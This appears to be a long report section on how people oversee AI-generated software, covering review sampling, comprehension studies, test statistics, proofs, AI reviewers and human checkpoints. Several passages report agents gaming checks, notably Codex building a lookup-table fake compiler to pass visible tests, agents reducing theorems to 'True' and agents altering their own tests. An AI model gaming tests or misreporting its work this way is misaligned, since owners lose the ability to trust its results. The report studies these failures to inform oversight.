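Reviewers can estimate how many faults a system contains by reading a random sample of its code. Suppose a reviewer spends 25 hours on 5,000 randomly chosen lines of a million-line system and finds ten faults. If reviewers find about half of the faults in the code they read, the sample contains about 20 faults and the whole system about 4,000. That is enough to reject the system, although the reviewer has located only ten of the faults. A 5,000-line sample is nearly useless for finding a single dangerous line, such as a deliberate back door, because it has only a 0.5% chance of including that line.

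People can also review something shorter than the code, as Sumner did with Bun's porting guide. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) found that experienced developers did not simply trust agents' code. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes these developers as keeping control mainly by prompting, approving plans and validating results. It then follows a harder case, a working healthcare platform whose operator had no formal software engineering training and could not have built it alone. Such an operator can judge a plan and try out the result, but can't read the code to check whether it follows the plan.

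Many developers seem to decide what to check based on how much time they have. LeadDev's *You can't verify all the AI-generated code* (2026) reports on a survey of more than 1,100 developers by Sonar, which sells code verification tools. Of those surveyed, 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code, but only 48% always checked it before committing it.

### Finding faults in unfamiliar code

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of familiar and unfamiliar code. Its 35 participants ranged from students to professional developers. Each wrote one short Java program by hand, produced another with a chatbot and only read the description of a third. The researchers then planted faults in all three programs, such as changing a plus sign to a minus, and asked participants to find them by reading the code. Participants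 did not know about this test in advance.

| Code | Faults found | Average time | Wrong markings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the participant | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 2.4% |
| Produced with the chatbot | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s | 3.4% |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | 12.7% |

Two of the three unseen programs were AI-generated, so the task in the last row is fairly close to reviewing an agent's work. Participants missed a third of the faults even though conditions were much easier than in a real review. They knew that there were faults, had a clear description of what the code should do and had to read only one method (Java's term for a function).

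Having written the code may help less in real reviews than in this experiment. Participants said they found 59% of the faults in their own code, and 34% of those in the chatbot's code, because they remembered the original. Memory helps people notice that someone has changed their code, but not that they misunderstood the task when they wrote it.

With the chatbot, participants spent about ten minutes less on programming and about 30 seconds more on looking for faults. For one method, the time saved is well worth it if the missed faults don't matter, but the result doesn't show what happens when hundreds of methods in one system are written this way. Ten participants said that they had checked the chatbot's code only superficially, and one described the approach as "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self." Participants also did not test the chatbot's code noticeably more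 than their own.

This result supports the prediction that people who did not help build a system will be slower to find its faults, but only partly, because the participants could not run the code or trace a failure to its cause. The experiment therefore measured review more than debugging.

People who receive a whole codebase can get stuck earlier than this. In a study by Eibl and colleagues, there were ten instances of participants being confused about how to use what the assistant had generated. One could not tell whether a piece of code was a database or a function, and another compared the work to debugging somebody else's code. In 20 of the 48 tasks, participants said a requirement aloud but forgot to put it in the prompt, which left them less to check the result against. Current tools rarely produce code that fails to start, but people may still forget to write down what they want.

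### What people learn while an AI writes

In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students had up to 50 minutes to build a web page for a variant of noughts and crosses. Some used an agent that edited their files. The others had a chatbot that gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt most of the code themselves. Afterwards, each student answered 12 questions about their own program, such as which functions it contained and what would happen if a certain line changed.

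The agent's users built more complete games in less time than the chatbot's users, but understood their games much less well. The difference between the two groups' average understanding scores was more than 0.8 times the typical spread of scores within a group (d > 0.8). If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.8 means that about 79% of the chatbot's users would score above the average for the agent's users.

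The students then had 20 minutes to add three features without the agent. Those who had used it earlier did only slightly better than the others, despite starting with more complete programs. When Balepur and colleagues allowed for that head start, the agent's users did worse, which suggests they knew less about how to extend their code. One student said the agent's comments helped them find where to add features, but wrote that "having not fully reviewed the code made it much harder to understand everything".

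Careful review may have helped. The seven students who accepted the agent's changes file by file answered 78% of the questions correctly, while the six who let changes through automatically answered 62%. But those seven also started with stronger web programming skills, and even they scored below the chatbot group's average.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised trial through a research programme at Anthropic. The 52 developers, mostly junior, had 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that helps a program do several things at once. None of them knew Trio beforehand. Half the developers could use a chat assistant running on GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution if asked. The trial tested the developers' knowledge of the library rather than of their own programs.

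In a quiz afterwards, the group with AI scored 50% on average and the group without it scored 67%, an effect size of 0.74. The AI group finished the task about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Anthropic reports that the gap in scores was widest on debugging questions, likely in part because people without AI ran into more errors and had to solve them. Anthropic sells coding agents, so it had no commercial reason to want this result.

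These experiments used chat assistants or an agent built on GPT-4.1, all much weaker than the tools of late 2026. It isn't clear which way better models would change the results. Oertel and colleagues point out that people who rarely have to correct an AI may learn less about its code, but that a better model may also write code closer to what they expect. None of these studies gave people a few weeks to study a large system after an agent had finished it, which a new owner would have to do.

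### What developers report

Surveys cover larger systems than the experiments do, but they record opinions. In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 64% of the practitioners surveyed named reduced understanding of generated code as a problem, but 21% mentioned better code comprehension when asked an open question about benefits. Both can be true, since an assistant can help someone read old code while adding new code that nobody reads.

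Citing an October 2026 survey by the research firm Coleman Parkes, InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) reports that agents have sped up code generation but moved the main bottleneck to debugging, comprehension and maintenance. Undo, which paid for the survey, sells software that records a running program so that developers can trace a failure backwards (Williamson, *Undo CTO*). The conclusion fits the experiments, but it adds little independent support because it describes the problem that Undo's customers pay to solve.

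Some developers may be reading less code because they see less need to. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) suggests, based on engineers' own accounts of their work, that reading code is becoming less relevant. These accounts describe how engineers spend their time, but can't show whether they would notice a serious fault.

### Large systems that nobody fully understands

A common reply to these findings is that nobody fully understands a large human-written system either. No one person knows all of Linux or all of a bank's software, yet organisations maintain both. Programmers also rely on compilers without reading the machine code they produce.

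The comparison with compilers is the weaker part of this reply. A compiler translates a program whose meaning the language already defines, but *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* points out that agents have to guess at intentions nobody fully stated and may change the tests that check their own work.

The point about large systems is stronger, but it doesn't account for how people share their understanding. When a fault appears in a Linux driver, somebody who wrote or reviewed that driver can often explain why it works as it does. The discussion around old changes may record which alternatives the developers rejected. Staff also learn a system gradually as it grows, at something like Google's 24 lines per change. In *Comprehension Debt*, Osmani (2026) defines the term as the growing gap between how much code exists and how much of it any person understands. Large human-written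 systems have this debt too, but generating a whole system can create nearly all of its debt in a week.

The objection is most convincing for old systems whose authors have left and whose documents are out of date. Their owners have already lost most of what Naur called the program theory. An agent-built replacement might leave them no worse off, especially if they keep the agents' specifications and plans.

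People may also be able to understand code without reading all of it. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) links incomplete checking to a loss of comprehension, but also finds that shared team conventions can help people understand code. If a team stores every price as a whole number of pence, its members can predict how an unfamiliar file handles money. But conventions are little help in predicting individual decisions, such as whether a refund includes postage.

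An owner can also ask an agent to explain any part of the system at any time, whereas a human author is not always available. Developers already use agents this way, though more often for older code. In *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025), developers asked about the existing codebase in 27% of their prompts and about changes the agent had made in 11%.

It is unclear how much such explanations help. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, two people who had the assistant write the code and then asked it questions averaged 86% on the quiz, while four who only delegated the work averaged 39%. But in the study of students' web games, the six students who asked the agent to explain the code had the lowest average comprehension of the four prompting styles compared, at 64%. The groups are too small for either result to be conclusive, and people who are already confused may be more likely to ask for explanations.

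Neither study scored whether the explanations were accurate. The nearest evidence comes from *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* (Balepur, Tomlinson and Schnabel, 2026), which tests how well agents understand code they have to edit. On most tasks, six agents stayed almost perfect as the programs grew, because they could search and analyse the code with tools. But when they had to merge the shared logic of two classes (bundles of related data and functions) while keeping every difference, their accuracy fell sharply as the classes got longer. The agents relied too much on names and had trouble with single-line differences.

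The same weakness could mislead an owner who asks for an explanation. Suppose two parts of a shop's software each have a function called `apply_discount`, but one rounds the price before applying the discount and the other rounds it after. An agent that relies on the name may report that they do the same thing. The owner could catch the mistake by asking the agent what each function returns for a particular price and then running both, but would first have to suspect a difference. The newest models in these tests were GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so agents in late 2026 may make fewer such mistakes.

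An owner could instead read the record of what the agent did, but these records are also hard to follow. In *AgentStepper* (2026), people who studied an agent's recorded actions had a median score of 64% on questions about them, and those with a purpose-built debugger scored 67%. The debugger was more useful for exposing a specific fault. One agent received a message that its edit had succeeded when the code had not changed, and users could spot this because the debugger showed the actual changes.

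## What tests, proofs and AI reviewers can replace

AI agents can write a million lines of code in days, but one person would need more than two years to read them carefully. Owners therefore rely on automated checks, though people disagree about how much of this reading such checks can replace.

### Two positions on unread code

One position is that people don't need to read code if they check its behaviour thoroughly enough. Users depend on what a program does, and reading is a poor way to find that out, since even careful developers miss nearly half of the faults in their own short programs. A machine can also repeat a check after every change. The strongest version relies on proof. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) describe how AI agents wrote a 1.6-million-line proof about xv6, a small operating system. The researchers didn't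 have to inspect the proof because a proof checker confirmed every step.

*Coding is NOT solved* (Ewerlöf, 2026) takes the opposing position, that owning a system requires understanding it. Ewerlöf argues that nobody can punish an AI, so a person has to answer for its failures, and "you cannot be responsible for what you don't understand". Ewerlöf accepts code that nobody has read for personal tools, prototypes and throwaway automation, and lists AI weapons as a grim fourth case. For everything else, Ewerlöf says, the effort put into understanding the code should depend on how many people a failure would affect, how far it would spread and how soon the owner would notice.

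A better argument for this position than accountability is that a check covers only what somebody thought to check, and choosing the checks requires understanding the system and its users. When a check fails, somebody also has to decide whether the program or the check is wrong.

The first position still requires some understanding, because somebody has to know what the program should do. The disagreement is over whether an owner must also know how the code does it.

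### What each method certifies

Suppose the insurer wants to check its ported premium calculator. An example test covers only one case, such as whether a 40-year-old driver with no claims is charged £412, so the calculator could still give a 41-year-old the wrong price.

The insurer can check many more cases by using the old program's output as the expected answer. In *RepoZero*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used this method to test agents on rewriting libraries in another language. A second agent could generate any number of test cases. But this method treats the original's bugs as correct, and it works only when the same input always produces the same output. Zhang and colleagues ran every test case 20 times and discarded those whose output varied, for example with the time of day. Programs that deal with clocks, networks or many simultaneous users have a lot of behaviour that varies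 in this way.

Random-input testing, such as fuzzing, reaches cases that no person would think of. By itself it mostly catches crashes, but when the new program replaces an old one, comparing their outputs on the same inputs can also put an upper limit on how often the new one is wrong.

A formal proof covers every possible input, but only for properties that somebody has written in a mathematical language. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark in which agents write both code and proofs, says a proof rules out "every class of bug the specification captures".

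An AI reviewer certifies nothing in this strict sense, but it can comment on anything, including whether a specification makes sense.

All these methods replace review more than they replace debugging or correction. A failing case gives a person somewhere to start debugging, and a good test suite exposes some regressions after a change, but neither shows why the program works as it does.

### What 60,000 passing tests can show

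Statisticians have a simple "rule of three" for tests that never fail. Suppose a program fails on a share p of the inputs it meets in real use, and testers pick n of those inputs at random. The chance that all n tests pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest failure rate that is still believable at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, at least one test would probably have failed. With 60,000 passes, the limit is 3/60,000, or 1 in 20,000. A service that handles a million requests a day could still fail 50 times a day. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take three million passes.

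The rule held in a recent experiment. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had agents write 48 programs that each passed 200 random tests, which puts the limit on each program's failure rate at 1.5%. They then ran every program on a million more inputs drawn the same way, and the worst failed on 10,469, just over 1%.

A real test suite violates the rule's assumptions. First, its tests are not independent, because programmers often write many similar tests for one feature, and these tend to pass or fail together. If 60,000 tests consisted of 600 groups of 100 near-copies, they would count as 600 tests, and the limit would rise from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 200.

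The tests also don't come from actual use. Bun's suite of about 60,000 tests passed despite 19 regressions, one of which affected only projects with an enormous number of long filenames. No number of extra tests on small projects would have caught it. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in the testing of Carlini's C compiler. The compiler passed a well-known suite of more than 900 C programs and over 97% of new tests that combined features in valid programs. But it also accepted many programs that break the rules of C, such as one that gives three numbers to a function that takes two. The original suite couldn't expose this because it contained only valid programs.

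Agents also revise their code until the tests pass, so passing those tests is weaker evidence than passing on fresh inputs. But programmers choose awkward cases on purpose, so a suite can be harder than ordinary use. The number of passing tests therefore can't be turned into a failure rate. The insurer could instead pick 60,000 past quotes at random and run them through both programs. The rule would then apply, at least while future customers resemble past ones.

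### Agents that pass the tests without doing the task

*SpecBench* measures how far visible tests overstate an agent's success. Its 30 tasks range from a small parser to an operating system kernel whose reference version has 110,000 lines. Agents could see tests of single features, while hidden tests combined those features without adding requirements. Nearly all agents did very well on the visible tests, but their hidden scores were often much lower. The gap tended to widen with program size. Among the worst tenth of results, it grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. But size explained only about a fifth of the variation, and some small tasks had wide gaps too.

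The most blatant case was another C compiler. Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC, stored the results in a 2,900-line table and wrote a "compiler" that looked up the answers. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The software managing the run kept the fake because it passed more of the visible tests. An owner who asks for several versions and keeps the one that passes the most tests could make the same mistake.

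Deliberate tricks like this were rare. More often, agents built features that worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test, including tests for joining tables and for grouping rows, but it failed when a query did both and passed only 35% of the hidden tests. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden test results "reward hacking", which makes it sound more like cheating than it usually was, though the result for an owner is much the same.

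Showing the agents tests that used several features together helped in some cases. It cut the gap for a database task from 35 points to 9, but widened the gap for the C compiler by 25 points.

The same team had earlier asked models from late 2025 to speed up code for graphics chips. In 74% of cases, the code ran faster in isolation but did not speed up the larger program that used it. Some of those may have been genuine improvements too small to matter. The share rose from 26% after ten steps to 58% after 100, so giving an agent more time to improve its score made the score less trustworthy. Zhao and colleagues also cite a 2026 benchmark by Thaman, in which reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) raised the rate of exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%.

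Stronger models had smaller gaps in *SpecBench*, but none closed it completely. The main agents ran on GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, so the best models of late 2026 would probably do better.

### Programs and models that fail together

An owner who can't trust one program might have several written separately, run them all and accept the majority answer. Engineers call this N-version programming. If two programs each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both will fail on only one input in a million.

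In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such failures are independent. Students at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more. Versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Later analysis traced most of these joint failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in the geometry.

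Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with coding agents, using the original specification. They generated 48 programs in three programming languages, using five agent tools and many models. Of the million inputs, 429 made at least two programs fail, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

Most of the trouble came from one mistake, which agents made in all three languages. The program has to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three. If the points lie almost in a line, that circle is enormous, although a much smaller one would contain them.

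Majority voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 per million for single programs to 131 for groups of three. But one very bad program accounts for more than half of the 387, so the improvement came largely from outvoting that program. The worst groups still failed 419 times, on inputs where at least two of their members were wrong. None of the Codex programs that passed the first 200 tests failed at all, so choosing a better agent would have worked better than voting in this case.

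Wider comparisons of models have found similar results. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) covers 12 models and 224 programming problems. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), the models in that study failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and a vote among five programs gave less than half the benefit that independent failures would have allowed. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models improve.

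Outside programming, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. These correlations overstate how similar the models are. If 50% was the right forecast for an event and the event happens, every forecaster who gave it 50% is wrong by the same amount, even if they reasoned differently. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a correlation of 0.68 between runs of the same model. Hard questions probably account for some of that correlation too.

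### What a second AI reviewer adds

An AI reviewer may miss the same faults as the agent that wrote the code. A second reviewer also helps less if it shares the first one's errors. Suppose each reviewer misses 20% of faults. If their errors are independent, together they miss only 4%. But if the second misses 80% of the faults that the first missed, together they miss 16%, which is only slightly better than one reviewer alone.

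A standard formula gives the number of independent opinions that n correlated ones are worth:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

If ten runs of one model all approve a change and their errors have a correlation of 0.68, their approvals are worth about 1.4 independent ones (10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68)). The 0.68 comes from forecasts by older and smaller models, so the correlation may be quite different for code review. But ten approvals from copies of one model are still worth far less than ten independent ones.

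Having a model review its own code can still be useful, because it may recognise a fault that it didn't avoid while writing. *Broken by Default* (2026) tested this with 89 pieces of AI-generated code that had proven security faults, asking each model to look for security faults in its own work. The models found the problem in 70 of them. Because the request specifically mentioned security faults, this result doesn't show how the models would do in a general review.

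AI reviewers that can edit code can also make it worse. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) found that Codex benefited from reviewing its own drafts while Claude Opus 4.7 did not, perhaps because Claude had already checked its drafts more thoroughly. In one case, a reviewer replaced a correct rule with one that failed the hidden tests. Self-criticism was also unreliable in the graphics-chip study. Asking agents to look for signs of gaming in their own work reduced gaming in some settings, but on a second set of tasks, one version of the request raised the gaming rate from 44% to 65%.

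The most useful AI reviews include evidence a person can check. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) had AI reviewers judge changes that looked plausible but were wrong. Of the 232 reviews that rejected a change, 216 showed a specific input and its output, or a command and its result. An owner who can't read the code can often run that command and see the failure. An approval includes no such demonstration, so an owner has much less reason to trust it.

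The owner can also test the checks. Mutation testing does this by planting faults in a program to see whether the tests catch them. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes agents, mostly running Claude Opus 5.5, whose tests for one component passed even with three planted faults. Another of their checks compared no files because the filenames were wrong, though an agent noticed and reported this. The study concludes that "only checks they cannot influence are evidence". A deliberately hidden fault is even harder for tests and AI reviewers to find, because it can stay inactive under every condition they try.

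### What a machine-checked proof settles

Proofs help avoid the problem of shared blind spots because a proof checker is a fairly small program that follows fixed rules. It rejects a faulty step however convincing the step looks to a language model. Owners still have to trust the checker. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post about the popular proof language Lean, mentions a bug that undermined the soundness of Lean's own checker, and advises running further tests on AI-generated proofs before trusting them. Agents can cheat here too, by using commands that tell the checker to assume a step. *GenDB-V* (2026), a system in which agents write databases with proofs, disables those commands and confirms that the agent has proved the exact statement it was given.

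A wrong specification is a more common danger. Suppose an agent proves that a function for sorting a shop's prices always returns a list in ascending order. A function that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The specification should also have required the function to return the prices it received.

Agents make mistakes of this kind in practice. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents translated CompCert, a C compiler that people had proved correct, from one proof language to another. The first audit found 1,091 theorems that agents had reduced to "True", which anyone can prove and guarantees nothing. The code had still compiled. Other agents found the problem by comparing the translation with the original, so AI reviewers can do very well when they have something to compare against.

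Kaashoek and Zeldovich wanted a theorem that xv6's files would survive a power cut. The theorem their agents proved assumed that the computer started with a fresh disk after every reboot, so it didn't show that files would survive. One of the agents' documents mentioned this assumption, but in a long list of minor details that the researchers hadn't read in full. They nearly missed the problem, and found out when they asked whether all the work was finished.

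Sometimes a specification leaves something out. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that agents wrote and proved. One encoder passed every proof but worked for only one of its possible settings, because nobody had specified the others. Finding such gaps takes a different kind of check. In *Formally Verifying a Compiler Using Automated Research*, the investment firm Paradigm lets people score points by finding cases where its formal description of a programming language differs from the real compiler.

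### The largest verified systems

Agents have greatly reduced the work needed to produce proofs. CompCert's original proof took about three person-years, and that of seL4, an operating system kernel, took about 20, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). In February 2026, Lean's creator wrote in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that AI could not yet prove a compiler correct. By November, one expert directing many agents had ported CompCert and its proofs in about six weeks. This was easier than proving Carlini's compiler correct would be, because people had already designed CompCert to be provable.

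The largest project by far is Anthropic's collaboration with the company Theorem, described in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Smith (2026) gives its size in the title *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's proof for the messaging app Signal as over three million lines long, but EconoTimes puts it at about 6.5 million in *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026).

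| System | Who wrote the program | Size of the agents' work | An important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 123 open-source libraries | People | 180 million lines of proof | Covers security properties |
| Signal's core protections | People | Over 3 million or about 6.5 million lines of proof | Covers one-to-one messaging in a small test program |
| xv6 | People | 1.6 million lines of proof | Doesn't guarantee that the system ever responds |
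| CompCert in Lean | Agents, following a human design | 4,908 proved statements | Excludes parsing and linking |
| Checkers for the answers of other programs, in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* | Agents | 87,245 lines of Rust and 44,653 of proof language | Relies on some trusted parsers |

The length of a proof is a poor guide to the size of the system. The proof for the xv6 kernel has about 240 lines for each of the kernel's 6,657 lines of code. In the three largest projects, people had written the program. Those projects show that agents can check human-written code very thoroughly, but they are not examples of agents generating whole systems.

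The xv6 proof exposed real faults, including ten in the kernel, some of which could crash it. It also took a great deal of human thought. Kaashoek and Zeldovich wrote about three times as much text in instructions to the agents as in their paper. They read less code, but they still had to understand the problem. Several times, agents worked for days without getting closer to a proof because the researchers hadn't yet understood what they were asking for. The researchers then had to discard the work and start again with a more precise goal.

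Proofs are most helpful when the code changes later. Whenever Kaashoek and Zeldovich changed xv6, an agent repaired all the proofs within several hours. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 24 hours to improve the Lean version of CompCert. The improved compiler produced programs that ran 11.7% faster than those from the original CompCert, though part of that difference existed before the agent started. The theorem that compiled programs behave like their source code still held, so an owner could accept the new version without studying how it worked.

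People who ask for software in ordinary language rarely specify it that precisely, so a proof would have much less to check.

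## Whole-system generation compared with human checkpoints

Researchers could test whether human checkpoints make a finished system easier to oversee by giving agents the same request many times, letting half the runs finish uninterrupted and pausing the other half for human approval at set points. People who had not taken part in the runs would then look for faults in the finished systems, trace failures and make changes. Most of the available evidence is much weaker. It includes projects without a comparison group, ratings of three unrelated programs, and a company's account of why it changed its mind.

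### Ten applications built feature by feature

*Beyond Functional Correctness* (Kashif, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes ten applications that Cursor's agents wrote under close supervision, including an online shop, a social app and a blog. One researcher directed the work without writing any code. Cursor turned each project description into lists of requirements and features, which the researchers corrected. Cursor then built one feature at a time, starting with the database and server and then the screens. The researcher tested each part, reported problems and marked the feature as complete before Cursor began the next.

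The applications averaged 16,965 lines. Two researchers tried out every requirement and judged that an average of 91% worked, with a range from 85% to 96%. Of the 16 failures, 11 were requirements that Cursor had not implemented, such as letting users of the social app edit their posts. These gaps remained even though the method ends with a test of the whole application against the same requirements.

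The static analysis tool CodeScene also reported 1,305 possible design problems in the code. SonarQube, another such tool, reported 3,193 after the researchers removed 1,612 false alarms. Duplicated code and overly complicated functions were the most common problems CodeScene reported. In a vocabulary app, for example, Cursor wrote separate functions for easy, medium and hard quizzes, with about 150 duplicated lines and only 30 unique ones. A developer who finds a bug in the duplicated code will probably have to fix it in all three functions.

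The checkpoints covered what the applications did, and the method has no step for reading the code, so it isn't surprising that these problems got through. CodeScene was running in the editor the whole time, so one more checkpoint per feature could have had Cursor address CodeScene's warnings.

Nobody built the same ten applications without supervision, so we can't tell how much the supervision helped. The closest comparison is an informal pilot, in which Kashif and colleagues prompted Cursor on eight other projects without a fixed method. As those projects grew, they stopped running or developed serious logical errors. But the researchers gave Cursor feedback in the pilot too, and afterwards they changed the project descriptions as well as the method. Cursor also chose its models automatically, so it isn't clear how old the models were.

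The study doesn't measure correction either, because nobody tried to change the finished applications. Warning counts are a poor substitute, since similar measures in CodeThread and SlopCodeBench were bad at predicting whether later changes succeeded.

### Ratings of three systems

Software Improvement Group's *Agentic AI in software engineering works best with a human* (2026) compares FastRender and Carlini's compiler with OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that connects AI models to email, calendars and chat apps. The firm rates software from one to five stars against a benchmark of more than 30,000 systems. It aims for four stars in a new system, and says that a system with fewer than two behaves like old software that is slow and risky to change.

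| System | Human role, as the firm describes it | Maintainability | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastRender | No human in the loop | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Carlini's C compiler | No human in the loop | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| OpenClaw | Human in the loop | 3.1 | 4.4 |

The order is what supporters of checkpoints would expect, but the three programs differ in much more than supervision. Agents wrote the browser engine and the compiler in a week or two as experiments, and both programs have to follow enormous technical specifications. OpenClaw has users, outside contributors and maintainers who keep working on it. The firm acknowledges that it picked three visible examples, looked at each only once and did not run their full test suites.

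It is also unclear how much of OpenClaw people inspected. Software Improvement Group says that a human architect set the boundaries between modules and that people decided which changes to merge, but it doesn't say how many changes they read. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) notes that OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, instructs agents to write automated tests. In June 2026, Steinberger told developers to stop prompting agents and start "designing loops that prompt your agents". People may therefore have shaped OpenClaw mostly by setting its structure and rules, much as Lopopolo's team did at OpenAI.

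Good structure did not keep OpenClaw safe, either. One flaw let a malicious website take over the assistant by repeatedly guessing its password. The maintainers fixed it in about a day, which is some evidence that people could correct the system quickly. The ratings come from a firm with an interest in the result, because it sells the platform that produced them and ends the article by recommending it.

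### HumanLayer turns the lights back on

HumanLayer, a start-up that makes planning software for teams with coding agents, tried working without human code review and gave it up. In his conference talk *Why Software Factories Fail* (Horthy, 2026), founder Dexter Horthy says the company went fully "lights off" in July 2025, a term from factories so automated that nobody needs to see. Speaking generally about the consequences, he says that after a few months a team meets a problem that the agents can't solve, however carefully anyone prompts them. Somebody then has to dig through code that people stopped reading months ago, while the site is down and users are angry.

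That debugging failure led to a failure of correction. In the podcast interview *The Limits of Lights-Out Coding with Dexter Horthy* (Ruscio and Horthy), Horthy says that in November and December the company threw away its open-source codebase and rebuilt it, because repairing everything that was wrong would have been harder.

HumanLayer still sends small changes straight to an agent. For larger ones, people first agree on what the feature should do, often using mock-ups. They then settle the architecture, such as how the data is organised and how the parts communicate. Next, they do what Horthy calls program design, deciding on the main functions and which call which. Finally, they divide the work into "vertical slices", each a thin piece of the feature that works from the database to the screen, so that they can test it before the agents continue. People have also gone back to reading the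 code.

Horthy's claim that half an hour of planning can save hours of review is an estimate, and HumanLayer sells software for this kind of planning. The company also changed several things at once, as the FBI did when it moved Sentinel to smaller increments, and planning may not have been the most important change. In the interview, Horthy says the company's earlier view was to read the plans and skip the code. If HumanLayer worked that way during the lights-off period, its experience suggests that approving plans was not enough.

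Horthy thinks the problem remains even though today's models are much stronger than those of mid-2025. Training rewards a model for passing tests within one session, but bad structure may not cause trouble until months later. In the 2026 interview, he predicts that even Fable would produce "a ball of spaghetti" after six weeks of adding five features a day. He admits in the talk that he can't prove models are bad at maintaining code, though SlopCodeBench found that code usually gets worse when agents extend it alone.

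Willison reports that the AI team at StrongDM, a security company, has the opposite rule, that people must neither write nor review code. Its agents work from written specifications and test scenarios instead. Both companies could be right about their own products if StrongDM's scenarios catch the kinds of faults that HumanLayer's reviewers find by reading code. We would need fault rates from both companies to know.

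### How many checkpoints are worth having

Every checkpoint takes time, so a team can have too many. A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows what the best number depends on. Suppose agents write L lines in k equal stages, with a checkpoint at the end of each. At some random moment they make a mistake, and everything they write in the rest of that stage builds on it. On average that is half a stage, or L/(2k) lines. If each of those lines takes r hours to rework and each checkpoint takes c hours, the expected cost in hours is:

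rL/(2k) + kc

More checkpoints make the first term smaller and the second larger. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which happens at:

k = √(rL/2c)

For a system of 100,000 lines and checkpoints of five hours each, the result depends heavily on the cost of rework:

| Rework per line | Best number of checkpoints | Cost with 1 checkpoint | Cost with 10 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 hours (36 seconds) | 10 | 505 hours | 100 hours |
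| 0.0001 hours (about a third of a second) | 1 | 10 hours | 50.5 hours |

The case with one checkpoint is whole-system generation, because people inspect only the finished system. If agents reduce the effort of rework a hundredfold, whole-system generation goes from the worse choice to the better one. Lopopolo makes essentially this argument for merging with few checks.

A five-hour checkpoint is too short for reading all the code. At 200 lines an hour, a reviewer would cover only 1,000 of the 10,000 lines in each of the ten stages. Reading everything would take 500 hours however the team divided it, so it would add the same amount to every option and wouldn't change the best number of checkpoints. The five hours have to go on something shorter, such as approving a plan, trying out features or reading a few risky files.

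The model also assumes that every checkpoint finds the mistake, which is too generous to large batches. Reviewers lose concentration, and faults become entangled when many changes arrive together. Suppose the chance of missing a mistake grows in proportion to the size of the batch, and is 50% when people inspect all 100,000 lines at once. Suppose also that a missed mistake costs another 240 hours once the system is in use. Even with the cheaper rework, the best number of checkpoints is now five:

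| Checkpoints | Chance of missing the mistake | Rework | Checkpoints' cost | Expected cost of a miss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5 hours | 5 hours | 120 hours | 130 hours |
| 5 | 10% | 1 hour | 25 hours | 24 hours | 50 hours |

Easy rework favours whole-system generation only if people find the mistakes or the missed ones do little harm. Missed mistakes may do little harm in an internal tool, but not in the systems of a bank like TSB. Mistakes are easier to find when a program is ported, because comparison with the old program can expose many of them, whatever the size of the batch.

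Large batches can also make the human checkpoint take longer. In the podcast, Ruscio describes founders who had Claude generate the setup for their cloud servers in about a day. They expected to review it in a day or two, but they spent three weeks taking it apart and correcting it piece by piece. The version they kept was about a fifth of the original size.

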